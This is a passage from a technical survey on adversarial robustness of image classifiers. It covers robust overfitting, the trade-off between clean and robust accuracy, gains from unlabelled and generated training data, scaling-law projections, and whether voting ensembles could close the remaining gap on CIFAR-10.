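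If the kinks in the robust loss cause the instability, a training method that can handle kinks should prevent it. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a method, which uses a second set of weights, u, as an anchor for the network's weights, w.

1. Keep u fixed and run adversarial training on w for some steps, with an added penalty of (p/2)‖w − u‖².
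2. Move u part of the way towards w, and repeat.

A large enough p makes the penalised loss strongly convex. Replacing one of the n examples then moves the minimiser by order 1/n, even if the robust loss is not smooth. The resulting bound on the gap has no radius term, provided step 1 gets close enough to the minimum.

Robust test accuracy no longer fell late in training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. For a wide network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.8% to 51.7% with the ordinary robust loss and from 51.9% to 55.2% with the TRADES loss. Extra training data brought a separate gain. However, the method becomes plain weight averaging as p approaches zero, and weight averaging performed about as well in practice although it lacks the stability guarantee. The experiments therefore do not show that removing the radius term from the bound caused the improvement.

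Tian (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, attributes the instability to the attack. PGD uses only the sign of each entry of the input gradient. Suppose two nearly identical networks have gradients of 0.001 and −0.001 at the same pixel. With a step size of 2, one attack raises the pixel by 2 and the other lowers it by 2, so the training images differ by 4 at that pixel even though the networks barely differ. Tian's bounds depend on how strongly an attack magnifies such small differences, and the sign function magnifies them strongly. A broader class of PGD-like attacks has similar problems.

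In another experiment on how attacked data change during adversarial training, Tian froze a network at several points, used each frozen version to attack the images, and trained a new network on each resulting dataset in the ordinary way. The new networks generalised worse when the freezing point was later, and this trend matched the growth of the robust generalisation gap.

### When overfitting is harmless

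A model can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well, which statisticians call benign overfitting. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* that this can also happen under attack. Each input is yμ plus random noise, where y = ±1 is the true label and μ is a fixed signal vector, and a small share of the labels is wrong. The result requires the dimension d to be much larger than n², where n is the number of training examples, and the attack's ℓ2 radius ε to be at most ‖μ‖. Adversarial training of a network with one hidden layer then fits every attacked training example, including the mislabelled ones. When the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the attack, the network's robust test error is close to the share of wrong labels, the lowest error possible.

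Schmidt and colleagues' averaging classifier shows why this is possible. In an example with d = 10,000, a signal of length 6, noise of variance 1 in each coordinate, and 100 training examples, 10 of them mislabelled, the noise vectors are long and nearly perpendicular to one another. Each training input's inner product with the averaged weight vector therefore comes mostly from that input's own contribution to the average. As a result, the mislabelled inputs end up about 6.4 from the decision boundary, on the side that matches their wrong labels.

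The noise in new inputs is nearly perpendicular to everything memorised, so only the signal affects their average position. On average they lie about 2.6 from the boundary on the correct side, with a standard deviation of 1, so about 0.5% fall on the wrong side. An attacker with ε = 1 can raise this to about 5.5%. At ε = 3, the classifier still resists attack on practically every training example, but the attacker can make it misclassify about 66% of new inputs. A classifier that used μ itself would misclassify only about 0.1% under the same attack, so memorisation does far more harm at the larger radius.

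In the theorem, the robust test error stays near the share of wrong labels when

ε is well below ‖μ‖² · √(n/d)

up to constants. The right side approximates the distance of a typical new input from the boundary. Wang and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a simulation with 100 examples and 10% wrong labels, where the robust training loss went to zero and the robust test error settled near 10%. They see no conflict with robust overfitting on images, because their theorem assumes a particular data distribution and a limited radius. CIFAR-10 is also far outside the theorem's range, since it has 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 training images, and n² is 2.5 billion.

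### Three perturbation regimes in a vision transformer

In April 2026, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, proved a related theorem for a simplified vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and uses attention to weight them. One of the M patches contains the signal of the image's class. The signals of the two classes are perpendicular and have the same length ‖μ‖, and the remaining patches contain noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The result depends on the signal-to-noise ratio

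SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d)

where d is now the number of coordinates in each patch. Overfitting is benign only if n · SNR² is large enough, so halving the ratio requires four times as many examples. The attacker may move each patch by up to ε, and h is the length of the vectors that the attention layer compares.

| Perturbation radius | Behaviour of attention | Requirement | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
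| Up to order ‖μ‖/log h | Learns to favour the signal patch, as in ordinary training | n · SNR² at least a constant | Near zero |
| Above that, up to a constant fraction of ‖μ‖ | Weights all patches almost equally, so the network acts as a linear model | n · SNR² at least of order 1/(target training loss) | Near zero, but after M times as many steps |
| ‖μ‖ or more | Irrelevant | None | At least 25% for every classifier |

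The failure in the last row begins at a smaller attack radius. The two class signals are √2 · ‖μ‖ apart, so an attacker with a radius of 0.71‖μ‖ can move both to their midpoint. The classes then look identical, so every classifier has a robust error of at least one half.

The data contain no wrong labels, so "overfitting" here means only that the training loss is close to zero. This is weaker than Wang and colleagues' result with mislabelled examples. In simulations with 2 to 22 training examples, the boundary between high and low test accuracy followed a curve of constant n · SNR², as the theorem predicts. Zhang and colleagues found similar patterns on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet after adding noise to the images.

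### Where the explanations disagree

Stability theory, memorisation theory and the benign-overfitting theorems are all consistent with robust overfitting worsening as the radius ε grows, so observing this trend does not distinguish between them. Small radii are more informative, because the stability bound permits a slow decline in robust test accuracy at any positive radius, whereas the benign-overfitting theorems predict almost none below a threshold. Xiao and colleagues found a decline even at radius 2 in their 2022 experiments, but Wang and colleagues cite Dong and colleagues and another study as evidence that small radii prevent overfitting.

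Changing the labels tests memorisation more directly. The radius, sample size and number of steps in the stability bound do not depend on how confident the labels are, although the constants L and K might. Yet Dong and colleagues removed most of the overfitting by penalising confidence, as did Lee and Chung by using a teacher model with uncertain predictions. Researchers still disagree about which images cause the overfitting. Tian points out that Dong and colleagues attribute it to fitting images with a high adversarial loss, while another group attributes it to fitting those with a low one.

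Xiao and colleagues' 2024 experiments with anchored training favour the stability explanation. The networks still fitted the attacked training images well, but their robust test accuracy did not fall, so fitting the training set is not enough to make robust test error rise. Memorisation could still be responsible if anchored training changes how the network fits hard images, for example by relying less on their noise.

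An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by training the same student with Lee and Chung's confident and uncertain teachers, using both ordinary gradient descent and the anchored method for each. If instability causes the rise, the anchored method should remove it even with the confident teacher. If memorised noise causes it, the uncertain teacher should remove it under both training methods, and the anchored method should help with the confident teacher only to the extent that it reduces memorisation.

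## Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, by about eight percentage points for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. Some theorists attribute this loss to the data distribution, in which case neither more data nor a better training method could remove it. Others blame small samples and current methods. The answer depends on whether some images of different classes lie within 2ε of each other, so that their perturbation sets overlap, and on whether the loss persists as the training set grows.

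If an attack cannot turn two inputs of different classes into the same point, some classifier has zero robust error and therefore zero standard error. So any proof that robustness necessarily reduces accuracy must use classes that overlap under attack.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a distribution on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p ≥ 1/2 and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is Gaussian with variance 1 and a small mean ηy.

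Each weak feature alone barely predicts the label, but their average predicts it well. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A maximum-norm attacker with ε = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature, which changes their means to −ηy, as if the label were the opposite one. The attacker cannot change the sign of the first feature, because that feature is +1 or −1 and the perturbation is at most 0.06.

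Let A be a classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose first feature is right, and B its error rate on those whose first feature is wrong. Then

standard error = pA + (1 − p)B

An attacked input with a right first feature looks exactly like a clean input of the opposite class with a wrong one. The classifier gives the wrong answer to such clean inputs at rate B, and that answer is the right one for the attacked input. By the same reasoning, it answers attacked inputs with a wrong first feature correctly at rate A. Hence

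accuracy under this attack = pB + (1 − p)A

Since p is at least one half, this is at most p/(1 − p) times the standard error. A classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ therefore has a robust accuracy of at most

δp/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy (δ = 0.01) has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the limit is 95%, and the classifier that uses only the first feature reaches it. On this distribution, robustness therefore lowers standard accuracy by about five points.

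The bound holds for every classifier, regardless of how much training data is available, but it depends on the first feature sometimes being wrong. If p were 1, that feature alone would give perfect standard and robust accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in neural networks. On small training sets, adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST. As the training sets grew, the robust networks became less accurate than the ordinary ones on clean data. With the full CIFAR-10 training set, adversarial training at ε = 8/255 lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6%.

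### Trading boundary error against standard error

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) uses the split of robust error into standard error and boundary error to give a starker example of conflict. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between −1 and +1 on successive stretches of length ε. The best ordinary classifier labels every stretch correctly, so its standard error is zero. But every input lies within ε of a boundary, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers +1 has an error of 50% with or without an attack.

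Their method, TRADES, penalises the two parts of the error separately. With a surrogate loss φ and a network score f, it minimises the average of

φ(y·f(x)) + max { φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) : x′ in B(x) }

The second term encourages the model to give the same answer on clean and attacked inputs, and it needs no label. A smaller λ gives this term more weight. For networks with several classes, Zhang and colleagues replaced φ with the cross-entropy and multiplied the second term by 1/λ. They measured the following results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and on MNIST with a small convolutional network.

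| Weight on agreement (1/λ) | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: robust accuracy | MNIST: clean accuracy | MNIST: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, gaining the last six points of robust accuracy lowers clean accuracy by five points. On MNIST, clean accuracy hardly falls. The table describes the networks that one method finds from a fixed training set, and a classifier with higher clean and robust accuracy may exist.

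### Gaussian classes of unequal size

Overlap between the classes does not always force a trade-off. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, studied two Gaussian classes with equal spread and an ℓ2 attacker. If the classes are equally common, one classifier minimises both the standard and the robust error, as Bhagoji and colleagues had already found. If one class is rarer, the best robust boundary lies closer to that class than the best standard boundary does, so no classifier minimises both errors.

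Let the classes have variance 1 in every direction and centres at distance M on either side of the origin. Let q be the logarithm of the ratio of negative to positive inputs. Along the line between the centres, the best boundaries are at

ordinary: q / (2M)

robust: q / (2(M − ε))

The attack in effect brings the centres closer together. The features then carry less information, so the relative size of the classes matters more. The table shows this for M = 1, ε = 0.5 and 20% positive inputs, a case that Dobriban and colleagues plot.

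| Classifier | Standard error | Robust error | Positive inputs misclassified without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary (boundary at 0.69) | 11.2% | 20.8% | 38% |
| Best robust (boundary at 1.39) | 13.7% | 18.6% | 65% |
| Always negative | 20% | 20% | 100% |

Robustness lowers overall accuracy by 2.5 points, and the entire loss is on the rarer class. Under attack, the best ordinary classifier does worse than one that ignores its input.

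Other Gaussian settings have trade-offs too. With three classes, the best robust classifier may never predict the middle class. Under a maximum-norm attack, a trade-off can appear even between equally common classes, as in the earlier example with ten features. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) gives the error formula for maximum-norm attacks on classes of unequal size and proves that the best robust classifier is still linear. Linear regression also has a trade-off, for which exact curves are known.

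The unavoidable loss of standard accuracy can be tiny when the radius is small. In the table's example, reducing ε from 0.5 to 0.1 shrinks it from 2.5 points to about 0.04. The boundary moves less, and the two classes are almost equally likely near the ordinary boundary, so a small move loses little accuracy. For flexible classifiers, *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* gives a bound of order ε on the boundary's movement, and a weaker bound of order √ε for less regular boundaries. Neither bound directly limits the error rate.

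A radius that looks small per feature may not be small relative to the distance between the classes. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, changing each of 10,000 features by 0.06 moves the input a Euclidean distance of 6, which is the full distance between the two class centres in the weak features.

### How far apart image classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the gap between classes in four image datasets. For each image, they measured the distance in the maximum norm to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones.

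| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance between training images | Usual radius ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

Every distance is more than 2ε, and the MNIST classes stay separate even at the radius of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used. The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 training images, which were either duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy. Restricted ImageNet had a few similar exceptions.

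If the classes are at least 2r apart, assigning each input to the class with the nearest member is perfectly accurate and robust up to radius r, because moving an input by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, or 27 on the 0–255 scale, more than three times the usual attack radius. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification. They also noted that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' distribution are not separated, because its first feature sometimes disagrees with the label and its Gaussian features have unbounded tails.

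That conclusion depends on the populations being separated, but the measurements cover only samples. In high dimension, samples can be far apart even when the populations coincide. Suppose the images of two classes were pure noise, with each of 3,072 pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Among 50,000 such images, every pair would almost certainly differ by more than 0.9 in some pixel, yet no classifier could do better than guessing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the gap between sample and population, but argue that close pairs must be rare because none appear in the test sets. Test sets of the noise images would almost certainly contain no close pairs either, even though the two classes are indistinguishable.

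Kim and Kwon's confidence interval for the lowest adversarial risk does not settle the matter, because it applies only to inputs with added noise.

Human vision shows that a classifier can be both robust and as accurate as a person, because people recognise objects in images despite small perturbations. Human accuracy may still be below that of the best ordinary network. Tsipras and colleagues point out that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile features.

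Yang and colleagues also found that robust training methods generalise poorly on clean images. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 16 points lower on test images than on training images after adversarial training, compared with 6 points after ordinary training. Adding dropout to TRADES on SVHN raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Part of the loss in clean accuracy therefore came from the training recipe, although an ordinary network with dropout still did better on clean images, at 96.7%.

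### Losses due to too few examples

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) proved that adversarial training can reduce accuracy even when the best model is perfectly accurate and robust. They studied linear regression without noise, in which an attack never changes the correct target. Training returns the model with the smallest Euclidean norm among those that fit the data exactly.

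Suppose the true coefficients are (1, 0, 1) and the features are independent with mean zero and variances 1, 10 and 1. The only training input is (0, 0, 1). Ordinary training returns (0, 0, 1), which has an expected squared error of 1 because its first coefficient is 0 instead of 1. Suppose the input (1, 1, 0), with its correct target of 1, is then added to represent a perturbed example. The smallest coefficients that fit both inputs are (0.5, 0.5, 1), and the error rises to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75.

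The extra example was correct but still made the model worse. It fixed only the sum of the first two coefficients, and the preference for small norms split that sum evenly, so half went to the feature with the larger variance, where mistakes do the most harm. Another example that told the two coefficients apart would remove the error.

Unlabelled data can also repair the damage, through a method called robust self-training.

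1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled data.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train robustly on both sets.

In the regression problem, step 3 looks for the model whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's, among those that fit the labelled data and resist the attack. In the example, that model is (10/11, 1/11, 1), with an error of only 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited unlabelled data, this method never has a higher standard error than the ordinary model. The true coefficients also fit the labelled data and resist the attack, so moving to the closest model that does both cannot take the predictions further from the truth. They also proved that the method's robust error equals its standard error.

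For CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues used 500,000 unlabelled images and tested a wide network against 20 steps of PGD.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD training, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

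Unlabelled images improved both clean and robust accuracy. They narrowed the gap in clean accuracy between PGD training and ordinary training from 7.9 points, when neither used the extra images, to 4.6 points, when both did. Robust self-training against small rotations and shifts of the image reached 95.8% clean accuracy, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training without the extra images.

### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy too

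With few examples, adversarial training can even lower robust accuracy. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, proved this for attacks that directly reduce the information about the class. In their model, one feature determines the label exactly and the others are noise. The attacker can weaken the informative feature but not reverse its sign, so the true classifier has no robust error. If the noise features outnumber the training examples, the robust error of the maximum-margin classifier rises steadily with the training radius.

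Suppose there are 1,000 features and 50 training examples, the informative feature equals 6y, and the other features are noise with variance 1. A classifier can separate the 50 examples using the noise alone, with a margin of about 4.4. The maximum-margin classifier weights the informative feature and the noise in proportion to the margin each provides, 6 to 4.4. Adversarial training at ε = 4.5 reduces the informative feature to 1.5 in the training data, which changes the ratio to 1.5 to 4.4. The new classifier therefore relies mostly on noise, which doesn't help classify new inputs. Under the same attack at test time, its robust error is about 30%, compared with about 2% for ordinary training.

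Clarysse and colleagues found the same reversal in networks. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, adversarial training against an attacker who blacks out a 2 × 2 square of pixels gave a higher robust error than ordinary training. When the attacker could change the lighting in photographs of birds, adversarial training hurt with fewer than about 200 training images. With more data, it helped in both cases. Early stopping did not prevent the failure.

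This seems to conflict with the gains in clean accuracy that Tsipras and colleagues found on small training sets. The direction of the attack may explain the difference. Small training radii helped in linear regression because they shrank the coefficients, which suppressed noise, whereas Clarysse and colleagues' attacker weakens the signal and leaves the noise unchanged.

### Whether the loss shrinks as data grow

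Experiments disagree on how sample size affects the gap in clean accuracy between standard and robust networks. Tsipras and colleagues saw robust networks fall behind as the training set grew, while Raghunathan and colleagues saw the gap shrink on CIFAR-10. Both trends could be parts of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite an analysis by Min and colleagues in which, if the attack is weak, the gap first grows with sample size and then shrinks to nothing. If the attack is strong enough to change the true label, the gap persists even with unlimited data.

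Comparisons of published models are broader but less controlled. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* compared 186 robust models from the leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary models. Where it had results for an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture, the average losses in clean accuracy were as follows.

| Dataset and attack | Models compared | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
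| CIFAR-10, maximum norm, ε = 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, maximum norm, ε = 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm, ε = 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points |

CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but a tenth as many per class, so its larger drop in accuracy fits the finite-sample explanation. The larger drop also fits the overlap explanation, because finer classes are probably closer together.

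The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, while the best ordinary model improved from 87.5% to 91.0%. Only one of the 30 robust models used extra training data, so better architectures and training methods probably account for most of the gain. Much of the early loss was therefore avoidable. One robust model beat its matched ordinary baseline by 0.4 percentage points, although some of the benchmark's baselines were trained with an original recipe that has since been improved.

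The remaining loss could still have either cause. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison has 93.6% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model, and 75.3% robust accuracy. It fails on about a quarter of attacked images, so it is probably far from the best robust classifier, and we cannot tell from its clean accuracy how much clean accuracy that classifier would have to lose.

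## Is the shortfall due to data, computation or the training method?

The best CIFAR-10 networks still misclassify about a quarter of attacked test images. The cause could be data, if the 50,000 training images contain too little information for any algorithm to identify a better classifier. It could be computation, if the images contain enough information but no feasible algorithm can extract it. Or it could be the training method, if some feasible algorithm would do better than adversarially training a single network. Researchers can separate these explanations by adding images, adding computing power or changing the method while holding the other two fixed.

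### Images without labels

Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound is on the number of labelled examples, but in 2019 several groups found that most of the extra examples don't need labels. A robust network makes the same prediction for every small perturbation of a natural image, and training can enforce this without the correct label.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) proved in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* that, in the Gaussian model, one labelled example and on the order of ε²√d unlabelled ones give a robust error of at most 1%. This number of examples matches the fully labelled case up to a constant factor. The learner uses Schmidt and colleagues' averaging rule, with labels guessed from the one labelled example. In the earlier case with d = 10,000, about 99% of those guesses are right, so six inputs with guessed labels are nearly as good as six with true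 ones.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved a similar result with a larger constant. Their guarantee needs 72 times as many unlabelled inputs as the corresponding guarantee needs labelled ones. If half of the unlabelled inputs are noise from outside the two classes, the learner needs twice as many relevant inputs, and so four times as many in total. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reached the same conclusion for a Gaussian mixture.

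Uesato and colleagues trained on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and got 32.5% robust accuracy. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised it to 54.1%, and labelling those images raised it only to 55.5%. On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues gained 4 to 10 points by adding 531,000 unlabelled images, and the true labels added at most one more point. Like the theory, these results support the data explanation, but they suggest that networks mainly lack natural images rather than labels.

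### Images from a generator

Later work weakens that explanation. Since 2021, the most robust CIFAR-10 networks have trained on millions of artificial images from generative models that were themselves trained on CIFAR-10's own training set. The leaderboard RobustBench lists several networks with the same architecture, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million weights, but different extra training images. All were tested with AutoAttack or stronger attacks at ε = 8/255.

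| Images added to CIFAR-10's training set | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Real photographs | 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 100 million generated images | 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 50 million images from a better generator | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The training recipes also changed between 2020 and 2023, so the images do not account for all of the gain. Even so, the generated images did at least as well as the real ones.

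Whatever the classifier learned from 50 million generated images was already in the 50,000 originals or in the generator's design. Schmidt and colleagues' bound applies to every algorithm, including one that first fits a generator. In their Gaussian model, generated data would not help, because a generator fitted to n examples would centre its classes on the average that the learner already has, and training on its output would return the same classifier. The gains on CIFAR-10 therefore show that the original images contained enough information to exceed 57% robust accuracy, unless the generator's design supplied the missing information.

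*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares mixtures of real and generated training images. Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer for a fixed number of steps and tested it with 40 steps of PGD. Robust accuracy was 56.9% with only real images, 73.6% with only generated images, and 73.8% with 90% generated images. Robust overfitting probably causes part of the 17-point difference between real and generated images, because the network trained on real images saw each one about a thousand times and training did not stop early. A large supply of new images prevents that kind of memorisation.

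The remaining errors could still be due to a lack of data. A test would be to train one network on tens of millions of new photographs of the ten classes and another on as many generated images. If the photographs gave much higher robust accuracy, they would contain something that is missing from the original 50,000 and that current generators cannot supply. Equal accuracy would suggest that more photographs are not the main thing needed.

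Results on ImageNet hint that generated images may be as useful as real ones, although the experiments differ in many ways. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reached 71.0% robust accuracy with a billion-weight model and a dataset of a billion images. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reached 71.54% with the help of generated images.

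### The present record and a projected ceiling

Wu, Song and colleagues reported what appears to be the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, 74.97% (74.94% in one of their tables), for a larger vision transformer trained with 50 million generated images. Its clean accuracy was 95.76%. RobustBench did not list this network in April 2026, when the leaderboard's top entry was 73.71%. *VanillaBench* records 75.3% for its most robust model under AutoAttack, but RobustBench reports that an attack adapted to that model lowers its robust accuracy to 73.1%.

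The RobustBench leader comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who asked in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* how far more images and larger networks could go. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images, with few exceptions showing each image once. They then fitted the loss on attacked test images with a formula of the kind that language-model developers use to plan training runs:

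loss = A/Nˢ + B/Dᵗ + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, s and t are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and it falls as the generated images resemble real ones more closely.

Training computation is proportional to N × D, so the formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and dataset size. With good images, the best use of ten times the computation is a network about 3.0 times as large and a dataset about 3.3 times as large. Earlier record-holding networks were too large for their datasets. With the same computation as the previous record, a network with 79 million weights reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network with 267 million. The 73.71% network used more computation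 and 300 million different generated images.

The fitted curve flattens near 90% robust accuracy, even with perfect generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs available in 2024. Their largest run took a little over 10²¹ operations. If the number of weights and the number of images grow together, the formula implies roughly ten trillion of each.

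These projections extend the curve across about nine orders of magnitude, and every fitted point comes from a WideResNet trained with the TRADES loss. The vision transformer of Wu and colleagues has already outperformed the 73.71% network using a sixth as many distinct generated images from a worse generator. A change of architecture can evidently shift the curve, though this result does not refute the ceiling.

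*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also found that model size matters more than the amount of training data. Across 36 vision models, ten times as much training data lowered the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large lowered it by 13.4%.

### Images that people also get wrong

Bartoldson and colleagues compared the projected ceiling with human accuracy. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 test images altered by AutoAttack that their best network misclassified, and then the unaltered versions. They correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images, roughly 25% below their accuracy on the originals. If they would also have been right on every image the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the projected ceiling.

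Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer showed a recognisable member of the labelled class. In 39% of these, the attack had changed the image so that most people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from the perturbation set, which allows changes that alter what a picture shows.

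The lowest achievable robust error need not be 10%. The benchmark requires a classifier to give the original label throughout the perturbation set. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 training images of different classes were always more than 2ε apart, so a classifier could meet this requirement on those images even where people disagree with the label. The human figure could also be too high or too low. Three researchers are a small and unrepresentative panel, and the attack was aimed at the network, so one aimed at people might have fooled them more often.

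### What computation could forbid

Sébastien Bubeck, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn argued in 2018 that adversarial examples might come from limits on computation. They constructed a classification task in which it is easy to find a linear classifier that labels clean inputs well. A modest number of examples is also enough to identify a robust classifier, given unlimited computing time, but no efficient algorithm in the statistical-query model can learn one.

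In that model, the learner submits a function of an input and its label and receives the function's population average, with a small error, instead of seeing individual examples. Gradient descent fits this description well, since each update uses a gradient averaged over a batch. The theorem needs no unproved assumption about computing, but it does not cover algorithms that work on individual examples, such as Gaussian elimination, which quickly solves some learning problems that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can solve.

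The problem is hard because the robust signal is hidden in one unknown direction. Along that direction the two classes occupy alternating bands, and an attacker cannot move a point from one class's band to the other's. Simple averages of the data look the same as averages of Gaussian noise, so a query gives almost no information unless it is already close to the hidden direction. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction typically has an inner product of about 0.018 with the hidden one, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the dimension. A learner with unlimited time could try them all on the same small sample. A separate feature gives the label of clean inputs, but the attacker can erase it.

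CIFAR-10 does not look much like this task. On the hidden bands, gradient training would stay near chance until it happened to find the right direction. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under strong attacks has risen from 44% for Mądry and colleagues' network to about 75%, and the loss in the scaling experiments falls smoothly as networks and datasets grow. People also recognise most attacked images, although evolution and years of seeing may have given them knowledge that a network has to learn. Only the images that networks still get wrong under attack could plausibly have their class hidden in this way.

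A weaker form of the computational explanation fits better. Fitting a generator and training on its output takes far more computation than ordinary adversarial training, and it produces a more robust model from the same 50,000 photographs. But the extra computation is large and finite, whereas the theorem concerns computation that grows exponentially with dimension. The figure of 10³⁰ operations is a projection for one training recipe, not a lower bound for other algorithms. Montasser's lower bound on calls to the RERM does limit computation, but it holds for specially constructed classes.

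The computational explanation would be refuted if a training method using a feasible amount of computation classified attacked images as accurately as people do. Confirming it is much harder, because it is a claim about all efficient algorithms. The nearest practical evidence would be a search that used an extremely large amount of computation to find a far more robust classifier from the same photographs, together with repeated failures to match that classifier using much less computation.

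### Whether a single network is the weak point

The 2026 voting theorems are a reason to suspect the training method, since they show that a vote among many RERMs avoids the extra samples a single RERM needs in the worst case. In practice, this would mean adversarially training perhaps ten networks on random subsamples of CIFAR-10 and combining their predictions by vote.

The theorems do not predict the size of any gain. A vote helps only if the networks fail at different points of the same perturbation set, but attacks transfer easily between networks, which suggests that they share many weak spots. Each network would also have less training data, about 25,000 photographs with the half-size subsamples of Hanneke and Shaeiri's method.

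Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest another interpretation, that voting is a form of overparameterisation. They cite a result that an ensemble of random-feature models behaves like a single wider model. If the same held for trained networks, voting would help no more than using the same computation for one larger network.

The leading ensembles on RobustBench aim to ease the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. *MixedNUTS* (2024) combines a ResNet-152 with a robust WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million generated images. It reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy, while a single WideResNet-70-16 trained with the same number of generated images reaches 93.25% and 70.69%. The mixture gains about two points on clean images and loses about one under attack, but this comparison does not test voting over subsamples.

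A proper test would compare the vote with one network given the same total computation, and would attack the vote using the gradients of all the networks together. It should also measure, for each test image, the largest share of networks that a single perturbation can fool, because this share determines whether voting works. Montasser's analysis bounds its average for RERMs. If the share were usually below one half on images where most individual networks fail, training only one network would be a cause of the shortfall. A share usually above one half would mean that the networks make the same errors and that the shortfall has another cause.

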